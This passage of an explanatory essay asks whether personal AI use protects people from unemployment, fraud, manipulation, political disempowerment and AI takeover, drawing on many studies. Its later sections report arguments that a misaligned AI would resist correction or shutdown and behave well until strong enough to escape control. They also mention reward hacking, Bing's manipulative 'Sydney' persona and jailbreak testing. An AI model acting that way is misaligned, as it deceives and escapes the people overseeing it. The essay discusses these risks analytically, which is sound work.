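However, people who prefer a human may still choose an alternative that is much cheaper. Todd notes that most couples would like a live musician at their wedding, but most play a recording because it is much cheaper and more convenient. There may also be too few jobs in which people prefer a human, since not everyone can be an artist or a nanny.

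Legal liability protects fewer jobs than it might seem to. If the law requires a lawyer to sign every contract, one partner could sign everything an AI drafts, and the firm could do without the junior lawyers who used to write the drafts. Their skill with AI wouldn't help them much, because the firm needs a licensed lawyer who can be held liable.

Deployment will probably be slowest in physical work. Todd estimates that automating all manual jobs would take about a billion robots, but current production is in the millions. Office work is less protected. A system that could join a company like a new remote employee, using the same email and software, would spread faster than earlier technologies, which often required companies to reorganise first.

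In most of these cases people keep their jobs because of who they are, where they are or what licence they hold. A nanny who has never opened a chatbot benefits from parents' preferences as much as one who uses AI every day. Slow deployment is different because a company that takes ten years to trust agents with its accounts will want people who can supervise them until then, and a skilled user could earn good money doing so.

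### Tools that need an expert

Autor and Manyika, writing in The Atlantic, want companies to build AI that works with experts instead of trying to replace them. They argue that full automation is much harder than it looks because an automatic tool has to work nearly perfectly. Nobody would accept a lift that often got stuck between floors or a tollbooth that occasionally overcharged them by $10,000. A tool that works with an expert only has to make her better than she would be without it, as a stethoscope does for a doctor.

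A tool that almost replaces an expert can be worse than a modest tool or a perfect one. In 2009, an Air France jet was over the Atlantic when its speed sensors froze. The autopilot switched off, and pilots with little recent practice in flying by hand had to take over. They lost control of the plane, which was still flyable, and it crashed. Autor and Manyika prefer the head-up display, which shows flight data on a transparent screen while the pilot keeps flying. Airlines found fewer damaged tails and burst tyres when pilots landed with these displays than when an automatic system landed the plane.

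General Motors opened its "factory of the future" in Michigan in 1984. The plant was supposed to need hardly any people, but its robots tried to fit Buick bumpers to Cadillacs and sprayed paint on one another. The company closed it in 1992.

This is a convincing case for keeping people involved while AI is unreliable, and advice to adopt AI makes most sense for tools built this way. But Autor and Manyika limit their argument to work that can't yet be fully automated. They think it would be ridiculous to collaborate with a car's transmission, because it doesn't need help. If an AI did a bookkeeper's whole job as dependably as a gearbox changes gear, their argument would give a client no reason to keep her. In August 2025, they expected AI to fall short of such full automation for most of the next decade.

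Once full automation is reliable and cheaper, few employers will reject it to preserve their employees' skills. A hospital might still pay more for software that keeps its radiologists in practice, perhaps because a regulator or a union insists.

### Whether such systems are coming

AI in December 2026 is much better at some tasks than others. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) said that OpenAI's GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". Those problems are among the most famous in mathematics. Patel thinks AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and best at tasks whose results a computer can check.

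Patel nevertheless expects this to change quickly. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was at least most of a decade away. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) forecasts AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

The reasoning is that computers can check many results in AI research, as they can in mathematics. For example, they can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen. AI could therefore become excellent at AI research while still being bad at editing videos. It would then make discoveries that improve AI at everything else. Patel imagines as much progress in one year as between GPT-3, released in 2020, and GPT-6.

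Cindy Wu, one of Patel's readers, objected that somebody first has to define a measure of success that an AI can't satisfy by cheating, which she considers most of the work. Patel replied that past discoveries have spread well beyond the problems they were meant for. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also proved good at writing text and generating images. That is a fair point about the past, but the same discoveries have so far produced a system that can't do a video editor's job, so they don't spread to every task at once.

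Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful about the speed. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI research will speed itself up in this way over the next three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50 percent. They disagree mainly about how far AI could improve itself with a fixed supply of chips and data. Kokotajlo thinks better methods alone could take it a very long way, but Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

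In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Cal Newport (2026) rejects the idea that superintelligence will arrive soon. He writes that nobody knows how to build such a machine, or whether it is possible, and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. He regards AI that programs better versions of itself as a story that futurists have told since the 1960s. Newport is right that nobody has built such a machine. But his short post mostly asserts that many key innovations are missing without saying which ones, so readers can't easily judge how long they might take.

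The objection to adoption advice also applies to AI far less capable than superintelligence, so it could hold even if Newport is right about superintelligence. An AI that was no cleverer than an average bookkeeper, but worked without supervision at a tenth of her price, would take away most of her income.

If Patel is right, a bookkeeper who starts learning to use AI today has just over three years to benefit from it. If Erdil's median date is right, she has about fourteen. But both dates are for AI that can do everything, and she could lose her job to AI years earlier.

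## Whether AI users are safer from fraud, hacking and manipulation

A thief with a cloned voice could take the bookkeeper's savings next week, even if she keeps her job until 2040. Personal experience with AI could more plausibly protect someone directly from fraud, hacking and manipulation than from the other three kinds of risk. A person who reads chatbot answers every day may learn to recognize patterns in AI output and become harder to fool. She could also ask an AI tool to check a suspicious email, a piece of code or a politician's claim.

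### Recognising text written by AI

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) provides the best evidence that familiarity with AI helps. Nine paid freelancers judged whether short nonfiction articles were written by humans or AI. Half the articles came from American publications, and AI wrote the other half under the same headlines. Nobody told the freelancers which ones they had got wrong.

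Four of the nine participants rarely or never used AI for writing. In a first batch of 60 articles, they caught 57 percent of the AI articles and mistook about 52 percent of the human ones for AI. They did about as well as guessing, yet they felt confident. The other five, who often used AI for writing, caught 93 percent of the AI articles and misjudged about 3 percent of the human ones. These five went on to judge 300 articles in all, and their majority vote was wrong only once. They knew which words AI overuses, such as "crucial" and "testament", and that people make more grammatical mistakes than AI does.

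One of the five, an early participant who edited AI text every day, did almost perfectly, so the researchers recruited the other four for their similar backgrounds. All four also did well, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but people who edit for a living may simply read more carefully. Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan holidays may not have the same skill.

One of the five also lost the skill abruptly when OpenAI released a new model, o1-pro, during the study.

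| Who wrote the AI articles | Caught by majority vote | Caught by the weakest of the five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 100% | 93% |
| o1-pro | 97% | 17% |
| o1-pro, told to sound human | 100% | 0% |

That person had relied too much on informal writing as a sign of a human author. Someone reading alone at home has no panel of five to outvote her when the clue she relies on most stops working.

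Larger studies give less reason to think that ordinary use helps. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* found that the time people had spent with AI had a negligible effect on whether they could recognise its writing, but that training with feedback on each answer helped.

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) reports two series of experiments with more than 3,800 people in total, the first using GPT-4 and the second the newer GPT-5. Each person read a short story about something like a lie or a misunderstanding, then saw two answers to a question about it, one from a human and one from AI. Scores for picking out the AI's answer fell from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with GPT-5, on a scale where 0 means guessing. Scores for picking out the human's answer fell from 1.10 to 0.27. Frequent chatbot users did better than others in one of the two GPT-5 tasks and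 in neither of the GPT-4 tasks.

Looking closely is also tiring. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found that people got better at judging news items over the first 15 to 20, then worse after about 30. Most people receive more than 30 messages a day.

### Cloned voices, fake pictures and scam emails

A phone call gives the victim less time to think than an article does. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker's about 80 percent of the time. They recognised a voice as AI only about 60 percent of the time.

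Practice seems to help people only a little in detecting fake voices. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large experiment in English and Mandarin in which listeners caught about 73 percent of the fakes, and hearing examples first improved this only slightly. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake speech but didn't help them identify it. The 22 people in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) did slightly worse than chance on recordings of scam calls, and those who had learned about phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords or money, did no better. That sample is tiny, but its result agrees with the others.

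Experience with AI may help more with spotting fake images. *What you see is not what you get anymore* found that people who had used AI image tools recognised fake images more often on average, though even the more expert users may have been overconfident. Older people did worse, so age could partly explain the difference between users and non-users. *Is this real?* found that people with better internet skills and people who thought more analytically were better at telling fake videos from real ones. Neither study shows that starting to use AI would make someone better at spotting fakes.

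People used to be able to spot scam emails by their clumsy, impersonal writing. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested emails that AI had written using public social media data. People with moderate knowledge of phishing found them realistic, and less suspicious than ordinary phishing emails. Personal detail was weak in seven of the ten AI emails that people suspected most, but in only two of the ten they suspected least. Posting less about oneself might therefore protect people better than studying how chatbots write.

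If a father gets a call that seems to be from his daughter in jail, he would do better to hang up and call her usual number than to listen for flaws in the voice. He can do this even if he has never used AI.

### Letting AI do the checking

AI has become much better than most people at recognising AI. GPT-5 scored about 2 on both tasks, where people scored 0.77 and 0.27. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave current models single documents and simply asked whether a human or an AI wrote them. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97 percent of the texts written entirely by AI, and mistook one human author in 9,687 for AI.

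Almost anyone can get this benefit by pasting a text into a leading model or asking a relative to do it. A year's practice with chatbots would add little, because the model supplies the skill.

But knowing whether AI wrote a message doesn't tell the bookkeeper whether it is honest, since her bank may use AI to write a genuine reminder and a con artist may write his own emails. High scores for recognising authorship also don't show how often the model would be right if she asked it whether an email looks like a scam, though asking seems sensible. In *Is this real?*, people also beat the detection software on videos, although they struggled with still images.

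The same ability creates a new risk for people who write anonymously. Desai and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 could name the account behind 69 percent of comments by very active users of Reddit, a discussion website, from the comment alone. It also identified who wrote 55 percent of 15,000 anonymous reviews of scientific papers that had never been public. People who have published a lot under their own names are most at risk, whether or not they use AI. A scammer who links an anonymous post about a divorce to a real name could use it to write a very convincing email.

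### Whether familiarity makes people harder to persuade

Manipulation can also work through arguments, without a fake identity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 written conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. AI still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

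AI's lead seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages. Under those limits, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching.

Changing one's mind after hearing a good argument is harmless, but it is worrying that people could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of what they heard that was inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had made things up. Most of the effect on opinions faded, though, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

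Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 characteristics of the listeners changed AI's lead over human persuaders. The only two that clearly did were how far people already agreed and how much they knew about the issue. AI's lead was somewhat smaller among better-informed people, which is some reason to read about an issue before discussing it with a chatbot.

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had participants use it for four weeks before it tried to persuade anyone. For the next eight weeks, it quietly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

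The secret campaign moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, although a broader measure of opinion showed a small effect. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points. The secret campaign had few chances to raise the subject, and four in ten of its targets never heard the chatbot mention basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities. Among those who did get its arguments, the estimated effect was about a fifth of the open conversation's, perhaps because a passing mention is much weaker than a whole conversation on the subject.

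Velez and colleagues measured familiarity and found no sign that it protected people. The effect was larger among those who had used the chatbot most before the campaign began, and among people who had reported moderate use of AI before the study, but most differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) had a similar result. An AI assistant argued against a budget that experts had recommended, and of the 407 participants, those who rated their own knowledge of AI higher relied on the assistant more, though they may not have known more.

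A few sentences of warning worked better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned some participants, but not others, that people can instruct AI to persuade and that it may present only one side of an issue. All of them then talked with an AI that tried to change their political views. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in opinion by about half. It took about a minute and required no experience with AI. Participants read it just before the conversation, so it may do less for someone who read it a month ago.

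None of these studies gave a random group months of practice with AI and then tested whether they were harder to fool. For now, the claim that using AI teaches people to resist it rests mostly on evidence from five skilled readers of articles.

### When the AI tool helps the thief

An AI tool is useful partly because it can reach a person's files and accounts, but a thief may be able to use that access too. On 29 October 2026, thieves took $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance over nearly four hours. They had spent months getting into its systems through fake job interviews, a tampered developer tool and the company's own AI tools, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026). Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) adds that they controlled engineers' computers and used an internal AI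 tool to reach the systems that held the currency.

The AI tool was only one step in the theft, and the thieves might have found another way. But the engineers presumably knew far more about software than most people who take up AI, and this did not stop the theft. Being good with chatbots would not have helped Binance's customers, who depended on the company. Binance says it has replaced 98 percent of the affected assets. It also rebuilt systems and cancelled the affected engineers' credentials, Cabral (2026) reported in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*.

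The bookkeeper has the same problem on a smaller scale. If her agent can move money from her clients' accounts, anyone who takes over her computer may be able to make the agent move it. To reduce the risk, she can let the agent read bank statements but not make payments, and approve each payment herself on another device. Someone who follows the advice to adopt AI but skips these precautions could end up less safe than a colleague who still uses paper.

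### Flaws that other people have to fix

Hackers often get in through flaws in software that their victims use but didn't write. AI is now very good at finding such flaws. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (May 2026) that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks. It said the limit on progress was now checking, reporting and repairing flaws, rather than finding them.

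Anyone may inspect and reuse its ledger of flaws in open-source software, which shows how large the gap is. The May figures come from a copy that Openwall (2026) posted, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported to maintainers | Known to be fixed | Share fixed | Not known to be fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |

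Maintainers, the people who look after the software, were fixing a larger share of the reported flaws by November, but the backlog had roughly tripled. It may be smaller than it looks, because Anthropic doesn't always hear about repairs and maintainers had had little time to fix the newest flaws. But the table also leaves out flaws that Anthropic hasn't yet reported. The security company VulnCheck calculated that five months into the project, only 9.8 percent of the findings had reached a maintainer. People have to check each finding first, which is the slowest step.

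A person who runs her own website can ask AI to look for mistakes in its code, so knowing the tools helps her there. But she didn't write the software on her phone or at her hospital. For most flaws, all she can do is install updates promptly, which protects her only after someone else has fixed the problem.

### Protection against stronger systems

Recognising AI's habits will probably protect people less as models change. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, length was a useful clue that an answer came from GPT-4 but a much poorer clue for GPT-5, so anyone who had learned to distrust long answers would have had to learn new clues.

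AI checkers have a better chance of keeping up, because they improve along with the models they check. When Desai and colleagues asked models who had supplied the words in a text and who had supplied the ideas, GPT-4o, from 2024, got both right 27 percent of the time, and the best current model did so 91 percent of the time. But a checker helps only if it is about as capable as the scammer's AI and the company that runs it is honest. A criminal or a government with a much stronger private model could get past the checker on the bookkeeper's phone.

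Precautions that don't depend on spotting a fake should stay useful for longer. Calling back on a known number works as well against a perfect voice clone as against a poor one, and requiring two people to approve large payments still helps when one of them has been completely deceived. Even these precautions assume that the phone network connects the call to the right person and that the bank's computers carry out the bank's instructions. If an AI system could take control of those systems, calling a known number would no longer be safe.

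## Loss of political power, loss of human control and extinction

Loss of human control over AI is the clearest case of a shared risk, a danger that falls on everyone whatever their skills or preparations. If an AI system seized the phone network, it would affect every customer at once, including those who had used chatbots for years. Loss of political power is nearly as widely shared, though the few people who own or command the AI systems might escape it for a while.

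### How people could lose control of AI

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, gave three lectures on this danger in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions that humans make today. An ordinary person, or even Donald Trump, would have no more chance of stopping them than a private citizen has of stopping the US military.

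Christiano put the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as they can. In an interview published days later, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). These are personal judgements that nobody can check, and other researchers doubt that such capable AI is so close. But Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10 percent risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor (*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

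Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic still. They wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title Aaronson calls self-explanatory. Their argument and Christiano's differ in detail, but both run roughly like this:

1. Developers don't write an AI system's goals line by line. They train it by rewarding results, and can't be sure what it has learned to pursue.
2. Companies keep making their systems more capable, until some are better than people at nearly everything.
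3. A system whose goals conflict with people's has a reason to stop them from correcting it or switching it off.
4. If it is far more capable than they are, it will probably succeed.

On the first step, Christiano expects some progress from building better graders and from fixing reward hacks, in which a model earns a high score without doing what people wanted. According to Patel, Christiano thinks this will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control a superintelligence.

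Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a system to kill everyone by taking the energy and materials that people need to live, without hating them. Christiano is less certain. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, and that any survivors would have lost the power to decide their own future.

All four steps depend on how developers train their systems, how capable those systems become, and whether anybody can stop them, not on how well a bystander uses AI. The bookkeeper may be good at noticing when her agent invents a receipt, but the system that takes over might be one she has never used. Christiano thinks that even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could be too capable for people to control.

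The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that AI will wipe out humanity, because people are so spread out and resilient and would fight back. But in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) still fears catastrophes such as AI-designed germs and attacks on power and water supplies. Knowing how to use a chatbot wouldn't protect anyone from those either.

### How people could lose political power

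Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose power even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two things that keep governments and companies working in people's interest. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is that governments and companies need people's work, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. A ruler who orders the police to fire on a crowd, for example, has to consider that the officers may have relatives in it. They give South Korea and Taiwan as examples of autocracies that needed educated workers, invested in schools and the rule of law, and became democracies within about two generations.

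AI could weaken people's political power. If machines did most of the work, governments would collect taxes from the companies that own the machines rather than from workers, and an automated police force would not refuse orders out of sympathy for the public. People could still vote, but politicians might rely on AI to draft the laws, explain them and carry them out.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this the "intelligence curse" in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, after the resource curse, economists' term for the way some governments neglect their citizens because oil or minerals fund the state. Their Time article *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* describes work as most people's main bargaining chip.

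The comparison with oil states is useful but easy to overstate. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, which better support a milder prediction, that a government with its own income can keep its citizens fairly comfortable while giving them little say. Norway has a great deal of oil and is one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it was already a democracy when it found the oil. This suggests that strong institutions might survive the change if countries build them beforehand.

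Pensioners are another apparent counterexample, but nobody has seen how a government treats voters when it needs almost none of them for anything but their votes. Most pensioners no longer work, and governments spend heavily on them because they vote, but those governments still need the pensioners' children as workers, soldiers and taxpayers.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. If progress stalled while people still did a large share of the work, they would keep much of their leverage.

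Savings would protect people less against losing political power than against unemployment. Kulveit and colleagues mention an argument about English landowners, who began the industrial revolution rich and powerful but still lost influence to a new class of entrepreneurs. The bookkeeper's paid-off house would give her somewhere to live, but it wouldn't give her influence over the government. Government payments could even reverse the state's old dependence on its citizens, because a state that pays everyone's living costs has power over them.

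### Whether wide adoption delays or hastens this

*The Intelligence Curse* makes the best case that wide adoption helps. Drago and Laine want AI tools that make workers more productive, because companies and governments will then need workers for longer. In the meantime, more people can acquire businesses, data and experience of their own, and voters can pass laws while they still have leverage. Drago and Laine particularly fear that a country will start taking full automation seriously and go through it within a single election cycle.

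They claim only that a few extra years would be valuable, not that this would work forever. Their advice is also mainly for AI developers, who they think should make tools that leave a person in charge and spend less effort on agents that do everything. As evidence that customers want such tools, they cited Cursor, a coding program that kept the programmer in control and was then the fastest-growing AI startup. That evidence is much weaker now, since agents write most of the code at the leading AI companies.

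Kulveit and colleagues describe how adopting AI could instead speed up the loss of human control. A company that requires human approval for every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't, so it has to give up the approvals or lose business. An accounting firm that expects to automate its junior jobs may stop training juniors, which leaves it with fewer people who could do the work and makes automation harder to avoid.

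Skilled users of AI could contribute to the loss of human control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If these teams are more efficient but their work reflects people's values less well, they could take over important jobs and move the economy away from what people want, even though the teams still include humans.

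*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that each decision leading to a loss of human control could be reasonable. Suppose the bookkeeper lets an agent prepare her clients' tax returns. The tax office receives more returns than its staff can read, so it has an AI check them. Later the ministry rewrites the rules to suit the AI systems. Everyone has saved time, but a taxpayer who thinks her bill is wrong can no longer find a person who understands it. The paper calls such a loss permanent only if people have no realistic way to reverse it, so it might not be permanent if courts could still overrule the AI systems.

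Which effect is stronger probably depends on what people adopt. A bookkeeper stays involved if a program helps her check accounts, but not if an agent replaces her. No study has measured the overall effect, and she has very little control over it. If she refuses to use agents, her clients can hire someone who does. Using them lets her keep her income for longer but adds slightly to the pressure on everyone else. She is in the same position as Ana and Ben, who would both have been better off if neither had raced for the promotion.

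### Whether users become better-informed citizens

Supporters of adoption can reply that people who use AI learn what is coming and then demand that politicians act. A voter who has watched an AI agent do three days of her work in an afternoon may take warnings about AI more seriously than one who has only read about it.

Americans' use of AI and their worry about it have both grown. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who used AI every day in their personal lives rose from 14 to 21 percent between April and November 2025, while the share who never used it fell from 51 to 38 percent. Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. But people also read alarming news in those years, so the two trends don't show that using AI made anyone worry.

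Some users learn about AI's drawbacks from experience. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey in which 39 percent of chatbot users thought they were becoming too dependent on the answers, and 22 percent had felt manipulated. These users are learning about their own habits, which may or may not affect how they vote. Most people also use chatbots for things other than politics. Only 13 percent of Americans told Pew Research Center (2026) that they got news from chatbots.

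Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares users' political views more directly. Two-thirds of Americans want more regulation and 12 percent want less. The heaviest users also want more by a large margin, so using AI a lot doesn't seem to turn people against regulation. But people who hardly use AI want regulation too, so people can reach that opinion without heavy use.

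Liking AI may even make people less worried about losing control of it. In *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), 23 percent of those who strongly agreed that AI would make life easier were highly concerned about it becoming uncontrollable, compared with 64 percent of those who rejected the idea that it was useful. Fear may put people off AI, or good experiences with it may make them less afraid. If the latter is true, adoption could reduce the pressure on governments to regulate AI. But support for legal requirements was high throughout, at 73 percent even among people who thought existing regulation was too strict.

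Even if using today's AI tools did make people better voters, one voter would gain almost nothing from her own improved judgement. She would be safer only if many others learned the same lesson and governments responded.

### Using AI for defence and better decisions

AI can also help people prevent disasters. *Design Sketches* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, describes several possible tools. One would brief anyone facing a hard decision on who has an interest in it, what happened in similar cases and what nobody knows yet. Another would warn people when they were about to do something they might seriously regret.

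Such a briefing could greatly help a minister who has until Friday to decide whether AI should run the power grid, and the country could benefit too. Forethought hopes that better decisions would help humanity through the major risks from AI, though it describes its work as a rough research note and says the tools "aren't sufficient on their own". It also warns that similar tools could manipulate people, and that handing decisions over entirely could lead to the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The benefit depends heavily on who is deciding. The bookkeeper may get a better second-hand car by using the same tool, but her choice doesn't affect the chance of a takeover.

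Drago and Laine list more direct defences. Engineers could use AI to rewrite the insecure old software that runs physical infrastructure. Companies that make DNA to order could use AI to recognise orders for a dangerous new virus. Cities could test sewage for germs that are spreading fast. These measures would protect people equally, whether or not they use AI.

They also argue that spreading AI widely would make a takeover harder, because a rogue system would face many other capable systems. But they add that if AI could improve itself extremely fast, the rogue system would soon outclass the others, and the priority would be never to create it. They think slower improvement is more likely. Christiano sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies do not slow down, which would leave defenders little time.

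Even in the slower case, the strength of the defence would depend on whether power companies, armies and security firms had good systems and used them well. More people using chatbots for everyday tasks, such as planning holidays, would strengthen it very little.

### Finding faults early

Wide use has exposed faults before. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes slipped into a personality that called itself Sydney and could be volatile, manipulative or hostile. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and AI companies now usually adjust their products to prevent such behaviour.

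Publicity alerted developers to the problem, but Kulveit and colleagues use this story to point out that it also helped the pattern spread. The posts and articles became part of the text on which companies trained later models. Models from other companies, such as Llama 3.1, would then behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

Early discovery also works only for faults that appear in ordinary use before they can do serious damage. A system whose goal was to escape human control would have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to succeed. And if AI improves as fast as Christiano fears, a company may have dangerous versions before any customer has tried them.

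Deliberate testing is more useful than ordinary use. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that testing a system's limits is generally good, for instance by looking for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. He thinks this helps people understand AI more than it helps companies make it stronger. But testing leads to fixes only if testers record what they find and tell someone who can fix it. A few thousand people doing that carefully would probably find more problems than a hundred million users who just try again when something goes wrong.

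### Whether paying users fund the danger

Critics argue the opposite, that people who pay for AI are funding the danger. A typical subscription costs $240 a year, about one three-billionth of the roughly $740 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026, much of it in data centres for AI.

This comparison gives only a sense of scale. The subscriber may be paying OpenAI or Anthropic rather than one of those four companies, and part of her money covers the cost of answering her questions. But investors look at sales when deciding how much to lend or invest, so a dollar of revenue may bring in more than a dollar of new funding.

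Marcus called for a public boycott in September 2026. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had just written that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent, and that the company did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence to its intended goals. Marcus has lost faith that the US government will act, and sees a boycott as a last resort until companies can make AI trustworthy. He expects the objection that China would carry on regardless, and answers that it is time to make a deal with China. But only governments can make that deal, so his answer depends on the US government acting, which he no longer expects.

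Activists started QuitGPT, the largest boycott of 2026, over political donations rather than the risks of more capable AI. Public records had shown that OpenAI's president and his wife each gave $12.5 million to a group supporting Donald Trump, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. The campaign grew rapidly around the beginning of March, when OpenAI agreed to supply the US military.

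The boycott's size is hard to establish. Common Dreams reported the campaign's figure of 1.5 million as the number of people who had cancelled their subscriptions or stopped using ChatGPT, but Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, makes clear that it also included people who had only shared messages about the boycott. The campaign later claimed 2.5 million, counted in a similar way, while ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to Fox 4 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. That is fewer than 3 participants for every 1,000 weekly users. If all 2.5 million had been paying $20 a month and had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $600 million a year, less than a thousandth of what the four big companies plan to invest.

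Many of those who left reportedly moved to Anthropic, whose Claude became the top AI app in Apple's American store, according to Outlook Business' *'Cancel ChatGPT' Movement*. This was a success for people who objected to the military contract, because Anthropic had turned down the same deal over surveillance and security. It did less for people who fear a takeover, because the money went to another leading developer. QuitGPT argued that a boycott could work because the market is so competitive. That is a good argument for boycotting one company, but the ease of switching makes it much harder to reduce spending on the whole industry.

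Boycotts give politicians and companies a visible sign of discontent, and people can join one without waiting for a law. Kulveit and colleagues count boycotts among the ways consumers steer the economy, and expect them to weaken as people's share of spending falls. A boycott would therefore be more likely to work now than after AI has replaced most workers.

Alice Cecile, a programmer who fears terrible harm from AI, thinks refusing to use it is no longer enough. In *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, Cecile (2026) writes that boycotts might help, but "we cannot boycott it out of existence". Cecile wants people to aim for larger political changes, and says they must adapt to AI even if they don't need to adopt it.

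Several people who warn about AI use it themselves. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge using Claude and ChatGPT to help write and edit their paper. Mowshowitz thinks everyday use is nothing to worry about, but that working on AI's core abilities, or funding that work, is very harmful. Christiano has gone further and joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, hoping to reduce the risk from inside. These choices are consistent with their warnings if their work does more good than their use of AI products does harm. That is easier for a safety researcher to argue than for someone who uses AI for everyday personal tasks.

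### Small effects on an enormous harm

An effect can be far too small to protect anyone in particular and still matter morally. Suppose someone does something that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. With about 8 billion people alive, that saves eight lives on average:

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 8

Her own chance of dying falls by one in a billion. About 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year, so the average American runs a one-in-a-billion risk of dying that way roughly every five minutes. Her action therefore does almost nothing to protect her, but it could be among the best things she ever does for other people.

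The same arithmetic can make subscribing look harmful. Suppose the $740 billion of investment raised the chance of extinction by 10 percentage points, and every dollar contributed equally. A year's subscription at $240 would then cause about a quarter of a death on average. But each assumption is doubtful. Investors might replace a subscriber's money if she cancelled, or her payment might attract more of theirs. The 10 points are a guess, and much of the spending may have nothing to do with the systems that people fear.

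Someone who accepts that the number is roughly right has a moral reason to consider what she pays for, and a stronger reason to consider how she uses it. A programmer who uses the subscription to repair a hospital's software might easily do more good than harm. But neither using the subscription this way nor cancelling it makes a person noticeably safer.

### Measures that could protect everyone

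A government or a group of companies can change these risks far more than a customer can. The proposals below would protect the bookkeeper equally well whether or not she had ever used AI.

| Proposal | Who supports it | Main danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Companies stop improving AI's algorithms until they can keep their models and research secrets from thieves | Christiano | Loss of control |
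| Countries agree to ban superintelligence everywhere | Yudkowsky and Soares | Extinction |
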